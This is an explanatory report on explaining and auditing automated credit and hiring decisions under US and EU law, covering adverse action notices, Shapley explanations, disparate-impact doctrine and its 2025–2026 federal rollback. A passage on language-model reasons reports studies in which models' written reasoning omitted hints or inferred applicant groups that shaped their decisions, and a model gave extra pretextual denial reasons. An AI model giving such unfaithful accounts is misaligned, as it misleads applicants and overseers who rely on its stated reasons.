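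An employer therefore can't assume that a model is biased against the same groups that human recruiters have disadvantaged, or that it will show no bias with the employer's own job descriptions because it showed none in a simple test. Removing names from résumés is not enough to prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks found that the models could infer an applicant's group from details such as college affiliations, and that the models' written reasoning gave no sign that this had affected the decision.

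## Notices that explain a refusal

Someone who is refused a loan can't inspect the lender's model or see who else was approved. In the United States, their main source of information is usually the adverse action notice, which a company must send when it refuses a person or gives them worse terms. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender to state its main reasons, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a company that uses a credit report against someone to say where the report came from.

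The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives three purposes for ECOA notices: to make discrimination harder by requiring lenders to explain their decisions, to let applicants correct mistakes, and to help them learn how to qualify next time. The notices are worst suited to exposing discrimination, because an applicant would need to know how the lender treated similar people, and each notice covers only one person.

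### Who must send a notice, and when

The FCRA applies to "consumer reports," a broader term than credit reports. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), the term covers communications from a reporting company about matters such as a person's creditworthiness or character. The two laws therefore overlap for lenders but differ for everyone else.

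| | ECOA | FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must send the notice | Lenders | Anyone who uses a consumer report, including lenders, insurers, landlords and employers |
| When the duty arises | After a refusal, or worse terms on an existing account | After a refusal or worse terms that resulted at least partly from the report |
| What the person learns | The specific main reasons, or how to ask for them | Who supplied the report, how to get a free copy and dispute it, and any credit score used |
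| Timing | Within 30 days of a complete application | No fixed number of days, but employers must also send a notice before they act |

Under ECOA, a lender that refuses someone over unpaid debts has to mention the debts and can't just cite the credit report, according to the official commentary on Regulation B in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action* quotes the rule that failure to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason.

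An employer or landlord has no duty to give reasons. A rejected tenant can find out which company supplied a report and ask for a copy, but the landlord doesn't have to say what in the report led to the rejection.

A refused borrower's rights also depend on how the lender obtained its data. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. If the lender bought the history from a reporting company, the borrower can get a copy and dispute it there. If the lender asked the landlord directly, the borrower can only ask the lender what kind of information it received. This difference will matter more as AI systems use more data from outside the credit bureaus.

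### When a higher price is adverse

Scores often lead to higher prices instead of refusals, and it is less obvious when a price is adverse. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), customers sued the car insurers Safeco and GEICO for not sending notices after using credit information to set the customers' first premiums. The Supreme Court held that a first premium can be adverse even though the customer has no earlier premium to compare it with. But it compared the premium with what the customer would have paid if the insurer had ignored their credit, rather than with the best price available.

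Suppose an insurer charges $700 to customers with excellent credit and would charge $1,000 if it ignored credit. A customer who pays $1,050 gets a notice, but one who pays $950 doesn't, even though excellent credit would have saved them $250. The Court was concerned that people would ignore these notices if almost everybody received them.

ECOA has a similar gap. If a borrower asks for a loan at 10 percent and accepts a counteroffer at 15 percent, Regulation B does not treat this as adverse action, so the lender does not have to give its reasons. In 2003 Congress added a separate FCRA notice for borrowers who get materially worse terms than many other borrowers. A lender can usually avoid sending it by giving every applicant their credit score, with some general information about scores.

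A person who gets a loan at a high price may learn less about the reasons for the decision than a person who is refused. This is a weakness of the notices if stratification works mainly through prices, as Fourcade and Healy argue.

### How a lender chooses its reasons

The applicant in the scorecard example had 50 points and needed 60. To pick the main reasons for the refusal, the lender has to compare the applicant's points on each item with a benchmark. The CFPB commentary approves using either the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cutoff or the average for all applicants. Suppose the averages are as follows.

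| Item | Applicant | Average just above the cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 32 | 12 | 25 | 5 |
| Use of available credit | 25 | 20 | None | 18 | None |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 9 |

The applicant's main problem is payment history if the comparison is with people just above the cutoff, and length of credit history if it is with all applicants. Both answers are lawful explanations of the same decision about the same applicant, made with the same scorecard.

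With only three items, the two methods produce the same two reasons in a different order. On a longer scorecard they could produce different reasons, because lenders rarely give more than four. (The commentary advises that a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant.)

The choice of method affects what the applicant learns. A notice that cites "payment history" suggests paying bills on time, while one that cites "length of credit history" suggests waiting. Comparing the applicant with people just above the cutoff seems to teach more, since those people barely qualified and the applicant wants to qualify too. But neither method shows how much would have to change. This applicant needs ten more points and could get all of them from either payment history or length of history, but only five from better use of available credit.

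The lender also need not say how a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. The lender must list the real factor even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

### Mistakes in credit reports

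People gain more from a chance to correct their credit reports when the reports are often wrong. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measured how often errors occur in a study it reported to Congress in December 2012. A researcher helped each of the 1,001 participants review their reports from the three national bureaus. Participants then disputed any apparent errors that could affect their scores.

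| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found a possible error that could affect their score | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 21% |
| Had a credit score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk category, so could expect a cheaper loan | 5% |

These figures support both the bureaus and their critics. Most reports contained no mistake that would have changed the price of a loan. But if 5 percent of the roughly 200 million people with credit reports have such a mistake, that is 10 million people.

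The FTC study probably overstates how many mistakes people would correct without help, since few refused applicants have a researcher to guide them through their credit reports. It may also undercount the mistakes. When the FTC went back to participants with unresolved disputes in 2015, nearly 70 percent still believed at least some of the disputed information was wrong. Some of them may have been mistaken, but a bureau can also wrongly side with the company that reported the debt.

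Notices help most when a refusal rests on a wrong entry in a credit bureau's file. The applicant can recognize the error and often prove it, and removing it helps with every lender that uses the bureau. Notices help less when an AI system draws on many smaller data sources, because the applicant may have to find and correct the same mistake in several places. A wrong inference, such as a guess that someone is likely to leave a job, is also much harder to disprove than a debt that belongs to somebody else.

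### Whether people learn from their scores

In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman tested whether credit information teaches people to manage their credit better. Their experiment covered more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. The lender regularly emailed a randomly chosen majority to say they could view their FICO score, and did not send these emails to the rest.

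The emails reduced late payments slightly, and the average FICO score in the treatment group rose by less than one point. The emails may have worked by showing some people that their credit was worse than they had thought, since surveyed participants who got them were less likely to overestimate their scores.

Because people were assigned at random, this is good evidence that information can change behavior. The average effect includes people who never opened the emails, so the effect on those who looked at their scores must have been larger. Even so, the effect is very small compared with the gap of nearly 100 points between Black and White Americans. This fits the evidence that low scores come largely from missed payments rooted in childhood and family circumstances, which understanding scores better does little to change.

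The experiment is only indirect evidence about adverse action notices. The emails went to people who already had loans, most of whom had not recently been refused anything. A refusal might make people pay more attention, and specific reasons might be more useful than a number. But a notice might have less effect because it arrives only once, whereas these emails were sent repeatedly.

### Explaining a machine-learning model

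A lender explaining a refusal based on a scorecard only has to choose a baseline to compare the applicant against. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one item can depend on the others, so the lender also has to decide how to divide their joint effect among them.

Suppose a model predicts a 5 percent chance of default for most people, but 25 percent for anyone who has missed a recent payment, has a credit card at its limit, or both. The lender refuses anyone above 10 percent, and an applicant has both problems. Three reasonable ways to find the cause of the refusal give three answers:

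- **Remove one problem at a time.** Without the missed payment, the predicted risk is still 25 percent because of the card. Without the card, it is still 25 percent because of the missed payment. Neither seems to matter, so the refusal has no reason.
- **Start with a clean record and add the problems in order.** The first one raises the risk by 20 points and the second adds nothing, so the main reason depends on the order.
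- **Average over both orders.** Each problem gets 10 points. This is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that the popular explanation software SHAP uses.

A notice based on Shapley values lists both the card balance and the missed payment. This looks like the fairest explanation, but an applicant who pays down the card and applies again will be refused again, because the missed payment is enough by itself for a refusal.

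Krishna and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that common explanation methods often identify different variables as the most important to a prediction. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the methods, and many relied on whichever they preferred. A lender could try several methods and choose the one whose reasons sound most acceptable. The commentary on Regulation B already allows some choice of method for scorecards, but it describes two simple calculations and accepts other methods only if they produce results substantially similar to either one.

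If hundreds of variables in a large model each raise an applicant's predicted risk by a small amount, the top four may account for very little of the refusal. The lender can combine related variables under a broader heading such as "bank account activity," but that may be too vague to help the applicant.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders should avoid these problems by using models simple enough to explain exactly. Rudin's team entered such a model in a 2018 competition on FICO data, where it predicted about as well as far more complex ones. But the data covered a small set of traditional credit variables, and simple models may lose more accuracy on richer data, as in the Southern European study where a neural network clearly outperformed logistic regression. A lender would then have to weigh giving exact reasons against finding more good borrowers with a more accurate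 model.

### Reasons written by a language model

With a scorecard, the decision and the reasons given for it come from the same points. A language model can write a fluent explanation of any refusal, but it produces that explanation as more text, and developers have no method that guarantees the text matches the computation behind the decision.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models questions with a hint about the answer, such as a note that seemed to reveal it, and selected cases in which the hint had changed the response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages are out of date, and the study did not test loan decisions.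 But Karvonen and Marks found the same kind of omission in résumé screening.

In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, Mistral-7B gave extra reasons for denials in minority neighborhoods. Both versions of each application had the same finances, so the finances can't explain the extra reasons, even if each one sounds financial.

If a language model counts as a judgmental system under Regulation B, the CFPB commentary requires the stated reasons to relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision." The drafters had a loan officer in mind, but loan officers can also be wrong about their own motives, or hide them. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest, a student lender that let underwriters overrule its scorecard, sent some applicants inaccurate reasons.

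A lender can test a language model more easily than it can test a loan officer. If the model refuses an applicant and its stated reason is that they have spent only six months in a job, the lender can change this to six years and run the application again several times. If the model still refuses, the short time in the job was not decisive by itself. The test can mislead when either of two problems is enough for a refusal, so the lender also has to change combinations of facts. To find influences missing from the model's explanation, the lender has to guess what they might be and change those too.

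A safer design uses the language model only to extract facts, such as income and rent payments, from documents and has a scorecard make the decision. The lender can then take the exact reasons for a refusal from the scorecard, and the applicant can check the extracted facts. But the lender loses one of the language model's advantages over a scorecard, which is its ability to take unusual circumstances into account.

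### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB, the main federal regulator for consumer lending, concluded in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender can't excuse a missing or inaccurate explanation by saying its model is too complicated to understand. It added in a footnote that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. The CFPB did not specify how accurate the approximation must be.

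Many lenders use sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit next to boxes to tick. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest box if the real reason was something else. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to name the type of shop, not just "purchasing history."

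On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), it gave general reasons, including a new policy of issuing guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, but did not argue that its reading of ECOA in the circulars was wrong. It also announced that it was cutting back enforcement and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final."

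The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The CFPB did not remove it when it rewrote Regulation B in 2026 either. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, and none of them concerns notices. According to NCLC (2025), a consumer law center, lawyers can still cite the withdrawn circulars in lawsuits, and a judge may find their reasoning persuasive. In practice, a lender with vague notices now has to worry less about the CFPB and more about states and private lawsuits.

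(A trade article, Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 with the same message. The number and content are so close to those of Circular 2022-03 that this may be a confusion between the two.)

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Banks will also have to show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. This could help with errors in data from outside the credit bureaus. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

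### Whether a hiring score is a consumer report

Job applicants have no equivalent of ECOA's right to reasons, but they would have rights under the FCRA if an AI vendor's score counted as a consumer report. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed on January 20, 2026, are asking a court to decide whether it does. Eightfold sells screening software to large employers, including Microsoft and PayPal. The two plaintiffs, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, applied for jobs through its platform in 2025 and never got an interview, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc*.

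The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold does what a credit bureau does. It allegedly collected data on more than a billion workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*, and used the data to score each applicant. The plaintiffs want the court to treat this "Match Score" as a consumer report, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). The software also allegedly gave people labels such as "team player" and "introvert" without their consent or the disclosures the FCRA requires, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

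In its motion to dismiss, Eightfold argues that it only makes software, that employers use the software internally to analyze information applicants themselves provide, and that the FCRA does not cover this, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Eightfold also denied the claim about data collection, saying in a media statement quoted by Fisher Phillips that it does not "scrape social media and the like."

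Much depends on what Eightfold's software does, which is in dispute. A company that sells spreadsheets is not a credit bureau just because lenders use them to assess borrowers. Eightfold resembles that company if its software only compares a résumé with a job description, but it looks more like a bureau selling a score if the software adds information from elsewhere and sends the employer a judgment about the person. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' case gets stronger as a tool moves from organizing facts, such as employment dates, to scoring or inferring personal qualities. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* mentions another possible defense, an exemption for reports on a company's own dealings with a person.

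In a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores for hiring, the CFPB took a position close to that of the plaintiffs suing Eightfold, but it withdrew the circular in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The case moved from California state court to federal court in March 2026, and Eightfold filed its motion to dismiss in April. On October 1, Mills (2026) still described the question as open in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

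If the plaintiffs win, an employer that plans to reject someone because of such a score will first have to send them a copy of the report and a description of their rights. An applicant could then point out errors, such as a degree the software had missed. The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for willful violations, so a million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. But *Safeco* also held that a company does not act willfully if it follows a mistaken but reasonable reading of the law. Eightfold could therefore lose the argument about consumer reports and still avoid most of these damages.

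Even a complete victory would not help every applicant. An employer that gives résumés and its own instructions to a general-purpose model, without adding outside data, may not be using a reporting company. The applicant would then have no right under the FCRA to see the model's assessment, even if it was harmful.

### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, whatever type of business makes them. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved."

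Credit scores at first seemed to fall outside these rules. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau, calculated scores but left loan decisions to banks, which did not know how it calculated them. A person refused a loan could therefore get an explanation from neither. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by ruling that SCHUFA's calculation is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The bureau then has to explain its calculation. By similar reasoning, a European company that supplied a hiring score would have to explain it if the employer relied heavily on it, even if the employer made the final decision.

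In a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court considered what an explanation must contain. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts how a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit standing too low. The Court ruled that she was entitled to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied," in a form that let her understand which of her data the assessment had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

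The Court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. The scorecard applicant would then learn that ten more points for payment history or for length of credit history would have led to approval, but that better use of available credit alone would not. An American notice may list only "payment history." A company can't refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

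The European right covers decisions about phone contracts and jobs as well as loans, and it can apply to the company that built the score. In other ways it is weaker than ECOA. The customer usually has to ask for the details, while an American lender has to send its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. ECOA also applies when a loan officer makes the decision, whereas a European company may be able to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having an employee seriously review each case.

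Some researchers doubt that even a good explanation protects people. SmarterArticles describes several papers from 2026, including one by a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction." Another, by three researchers in Germany, shows that the most popular explanation methods can't reveal whether a decision was wrong, because they describe how a model reached its prediction whether or not the prediction was correct.

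The lender in the neighborhood example, which had addresses but no payment records, could give an accurate explanation of this kind. It could tell a north-side applicant that their address raised their predicted risk to 18 percent, and that a south-side address would have lowered it to 12 percent. But an applicant who had never missed a bill would not learn from this that their actual risk was 5 percent.

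## Disparate impact in lending and employment law

Disparate-impact law starts by comparing the shares of different groups that a company turns away, a comparison that no adverse action notice contains. Under this doctrine, a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group is unlawful unless the company can justify it, even if nobody meant to discriminate. This makes it the part of American law best suited to scores that leave out race but produce very different results by race, though the federal government has been abandoning it since April 2025.

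### The three-step test

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs outside its lowest-paid department. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white ones, and neither was closely related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, because the law covered the consequences of a practice as well as the motive.

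Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case that reaches trial now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt.

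Courts and regulators have used similar steps for lending. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 420 of 1,000 from group B, and rejected applicants from group B blame its minimum credit score for the gap. They show that without the minimum, the lender's other rules would approve nearly equal shares of the two groups. The lender replies that people below the minimum default three times as often as people above it. The applicants' expert then testifies that a model that also counts rent payments would approve 600 from group A and 510 from group B, with the same losses. If the court believes the expert and the lender still refuses to adopt such a model, the lender loses, even though its score predicted default as intended.

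### The four-fifths rule

The lender in this example approved 60 percent of group A and 42 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.70. In 1978 the federal agencies that deal with employment discrimination adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for such ratios. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. This lender's ratio is below 0.80, so it fails the test.

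The rule was written for hiring and never became part of Regulation B, but lenders adopted it as a convenient check. It can mislead, because the ratio depends heavily on how selective the company is.

| Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio of approvals | How often B is refused relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 0.70 (fails) | 1.45 times |
| 95% | 80% | 0.84 (passes) | 4 times |
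| 5% | 3% | 0.60 (fails) | 1.02 times |

The lender in the middle row passes, although it refuses members of group B four times as often.

The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. If the lender had only 50 applicants from each group and approved 30 and 21 of them, the ratio would still be 0.70, but a gap this large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time. With 1,000 applicants from each group and the same approval rates, chance would not be a plausible explanation. Under the Guidelines, agencies may discount a low ratio based on small numbers and may act on a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

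Failing the four-fifths rule therefore gives an investigator a reason to look for the practice that produced the gap, and the company a reason to prepare its justification, but it doesn't prove discrimination.

### What counts as causing a disparity

In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court considered an Alaska salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other workers were white. The Court held that this contrast was not enough for a claim, because the workers had to identify the hiring practice that caused it. Congress reversed another part of the decision in 1991 but kept this requirement.

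The Court went further in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), ruling five to four that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans as well as sales and rentals, allows disparate-impact claims. A Dallas nonprofit had accused Texas of directing tax credits for low-income housing to mostly Black inner-city areas instead of white suburbs. The Court added a "robust causality requirement" to protect defendants from having to answer for racial disparities they did not create. The majority feared that companies would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. Back in the trial court, the nonprofit lost because it had not tied the pattern to a specific policy.

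A lender could use this requirement to defend a credit score, since no single lender created the racial gaps in payment history. An applicant could answer that payment history keeps people from getting a loan only when a lender sets a cutoff. *Griggs* supports the applicant. Duke Power had not run the segregated schools that left Black workers with fewer diplomas, but the Court still held it responsible for requiring a diploma. If courts excused every disparity with earlier causes, disparate impact doctrine would apply to very few cases.

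### Credit scores under the effects test

The Federal Reserve brought disparate impact into lending in 1977. ECOA doesn't mention effects, but the Fed, relying on committee reports from the time, stated in Regulation B that Congress had intended an "effects test," modeled on *Griggs*, to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. Under the official commentary, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate effect.

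The commentary's example showed how much room this left lenders. A minimum income requirement for an overdraft line might exclude more women and minority applicants, but a lender could probably keep the requirement if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. Credit scoring companies produce this kind of evidence when they build a score.

Plaintiffs rarely challenged lenders' credit scores under the effects test, and no well-known court ruling struck one down. The large federal lending cases mostly concerned human discretion. In 2013, for example, the car lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million because dealers had added larger markups for Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Regulators challenged only the markups and, as in similar cases, treated the rate based on each borrower's credit as a legitimate baseline.

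The best-known challenges to credit data itself came from insurance and hiring:

- **Allstate.** Nonwhite customers sued over the company's insurance scores. An appeals court let the case go ahead in 2003, and Allstate settled and agreed to change its scoring formula.
- **Farmers.** The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that state law let insurers use race-neutral credit scores even if they had a racially disparate impact. Federal law mostly leaves insurance to the states, so the customers' federal claim failed too.
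- **Kaplan.** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sued this education company over credit checks on job applicants. Kaplan had no record of their race, so the EEOC's expert had a panel guess it from driver's license photographs. In 2014 an appeals court rejected this method, and with it the case. The judges also noted that the EEOC ran credit checks for most of its own jobs.

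None of these cases settled whether accurate prediction is enough to justify a score. The EEOC failed to prove the disparity. Lenders' customers would have the same problem, because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race except on mortgage applications.

A plaintiff who had the data would still face a strong defense, because lenders need to avoid losses and a score that ranks people accurately by risk helps them do so. A lender could even cite Bakker and colleagues' finding that current scores are too generous to Black borrowers as a group. The plaintiff's best chance would be to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. But for most of the effects test's history, doing so meant building a rival scoring model without the lender's records or the scoring company's formula.

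### The search for alternative models

The effects test influenced lenders more than the small number of lawsuits suggests, because bank examiners could ask about disparities without waiting for anyone to sue. Lenders estimated applicants' race from their surnames and addresses, compared approval rates, and checked whether they could drop or replace the variables that contributed most to a gap. A scorecard of a dozen items left few alternatives to try. Machine learning made the search much more productive, because a developer can train thousands of models on the same data and often finds several that are about equally accurate but produce different disparities between groups.

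In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had used freely available software on credit card lenders' models and found comparably accurate alternatives that narrowed racial disparities. The agency told the lenders to search for such alternatives themselves.

It is harder to say what a lender should do if the fairer model is slightly less accurate. The online lender Upstart let a civil rights law firm monitor its model from 2020 to 2024. The firm found an alternative model with smaller disparities for Black applicants, but the firm and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy Upstart would have to give up.

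In Alcarva's study of a lender in Southern Europe, a neural network trained to reduce bias was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary one but approved different groups at much more similar rates. A lender using the ordinary network could refuse to switch if an alternative must perform just as well, but might have to switch if performing "reasonably as well" is enough. Logistic regression was less accurate than the corrected network and had less similar approval rates across groups, so a lender still using it could not cite accuracy as a reason to keep it, though the lender could still object to the cost of a new system.

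### Executive Order 14281

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible," as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026). A president can tell agencies which cases to bring and which rules to rewrite, but can't repeal Title VII or ECOA by order.

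The agencies complied quickly. The EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases within about a month, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports that the EEOC stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact on September 30, 2025. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August 2026, arguing that they exceeded its authority and effectively made companies take race into account. In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

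### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

The CFPB published its rule removing the effects test on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for one. The agency adopted its proposal essentially unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

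The rule still covers a neutral variable if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favor or disfavor a group. It would apply to a lender that used ZIP codes to avoid Black borrowers, but not to Earnest's use of college default rates, since nobody alleged that Earnest chose them to discriminate.

The CFPB's main argument rests on ECOA's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that antidiscrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and such coverage fits their purpose. Title VII forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee. ECOA has no such phrase and bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The CFPB also noted that the Supreme Court has not found that every antidiscrimination law allows disparate-impact claims, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's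 *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*.

The opponents rely more on history. NCLC notes that the committee reports behind ECOA endorsed the approach in *Griggs*, that Congress amended the law several times without rejecting the effects test, and that federal agencies jointly reaffirmed the test in 1994. State attorneys general told the CFPB that ECOA, properly read, authorizes disparate-impact claims, and that the agency wrongly assumed consumers would remain broadly protected without them (Orrick, 2025).

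The CFPB has the better argument from the text alone, and the current Supreme Court gives text great weight. But the historical argument against the CFPB is unusually strong, because the 1977 rule came only a year after the committee reports and lasted almost half a century. Judges will have to choose for themselves, since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* means they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether they will agree with the CFPB.

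Two lawsuits ask courts to throw out the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C. in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB gave the public too little time to comment and analyzed the costs badly, and that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. They want to restore the effects test, the older, broader ban on discouraging applicants, and for-profit lenders' freedom to run credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

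A successful court challenge to the CFPB's rule might not help people whom lenders refuse in the meantime. ECOA protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. Lenders sued over a disparity that arose after July 2026 will probably use this defense.

### The Justice Department's constitutional argument

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued a formal opinion for the EEOC, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The office concluded that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional as the EEOC has applied it.

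The argument is that the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push private companies into doing so. The argument's other premise is that almost every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits have a reason to adjust their hiring until the racial numbers look right. The government would then be causing private employers to discriminate, which the Constitution forbids.

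The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, white candidates did better, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was intentional discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The office treats the case as proof that the doctrine encourages race-based decisions, but it may also show that existing law already punishes employers who react this way.

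Instead of rejecting Title VII's disparate-impact provisions altogether, the office reads them narrowly in three ways:

1. **An easier defense.** An employer only has to show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements are presumptively related to the job.
2. **Stricter proof of cause.** From the start of the case, the worker must identify a particular practice and present facts showing that it caused the disparity.
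3. **A harder test for alternatives.** The worker must prove that another practice would be equally effective, taking cost and other burdens into account, and would cause less of a disparity.

Suppose an employer's aptitude test passes 60 percent of one group and 42 percent of another. A different test would narrow the gap and predict performance equally well, but would cost $20 more per applicant. Under this reading, the first test is presumed lawful, and the extra cost alone could justify rejecting the alternative. The worker would almost always lose unless the requirement had no plausible link to the job.

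The Office of Legal Counsel wants disparate impact to serve only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. It relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read the Voting Rights Act similarly. The argument is serious and may appeal to the present Court, but it fits Title VII less well. In *Griggs*, the Court ruled against Duke Power after lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, though the office answers that the company's history of segregation made intent a real possibility. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it said it was restoring "business necessity" as *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove* had used the term, so it is very unlikely to have meant "necessity" to include anything convenient.

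The opinion also creates a problem for companies that look for fairer models, because the office considers even a race-neutral choice intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. A company that chose one of two equally accurate models because that model approved more Black applicants might face a lawsuit from white applicants. If it chose the other model, Black applicants could sue for disparate impact.

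On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a dispute over a Maryland county's race-neutral admissions policies, according to PRRAC (2026), a civil rights policy group. The case concerns schools, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the ruling could affect how disparate impact works in employment.

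For now the opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that workers can still sue them under Title VII. The opinion covers only Title VII and expressly does not address age discrimination. The Uniform Guidelines, which the office calls unlawful in part, were still in force when it wrote the opinion. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

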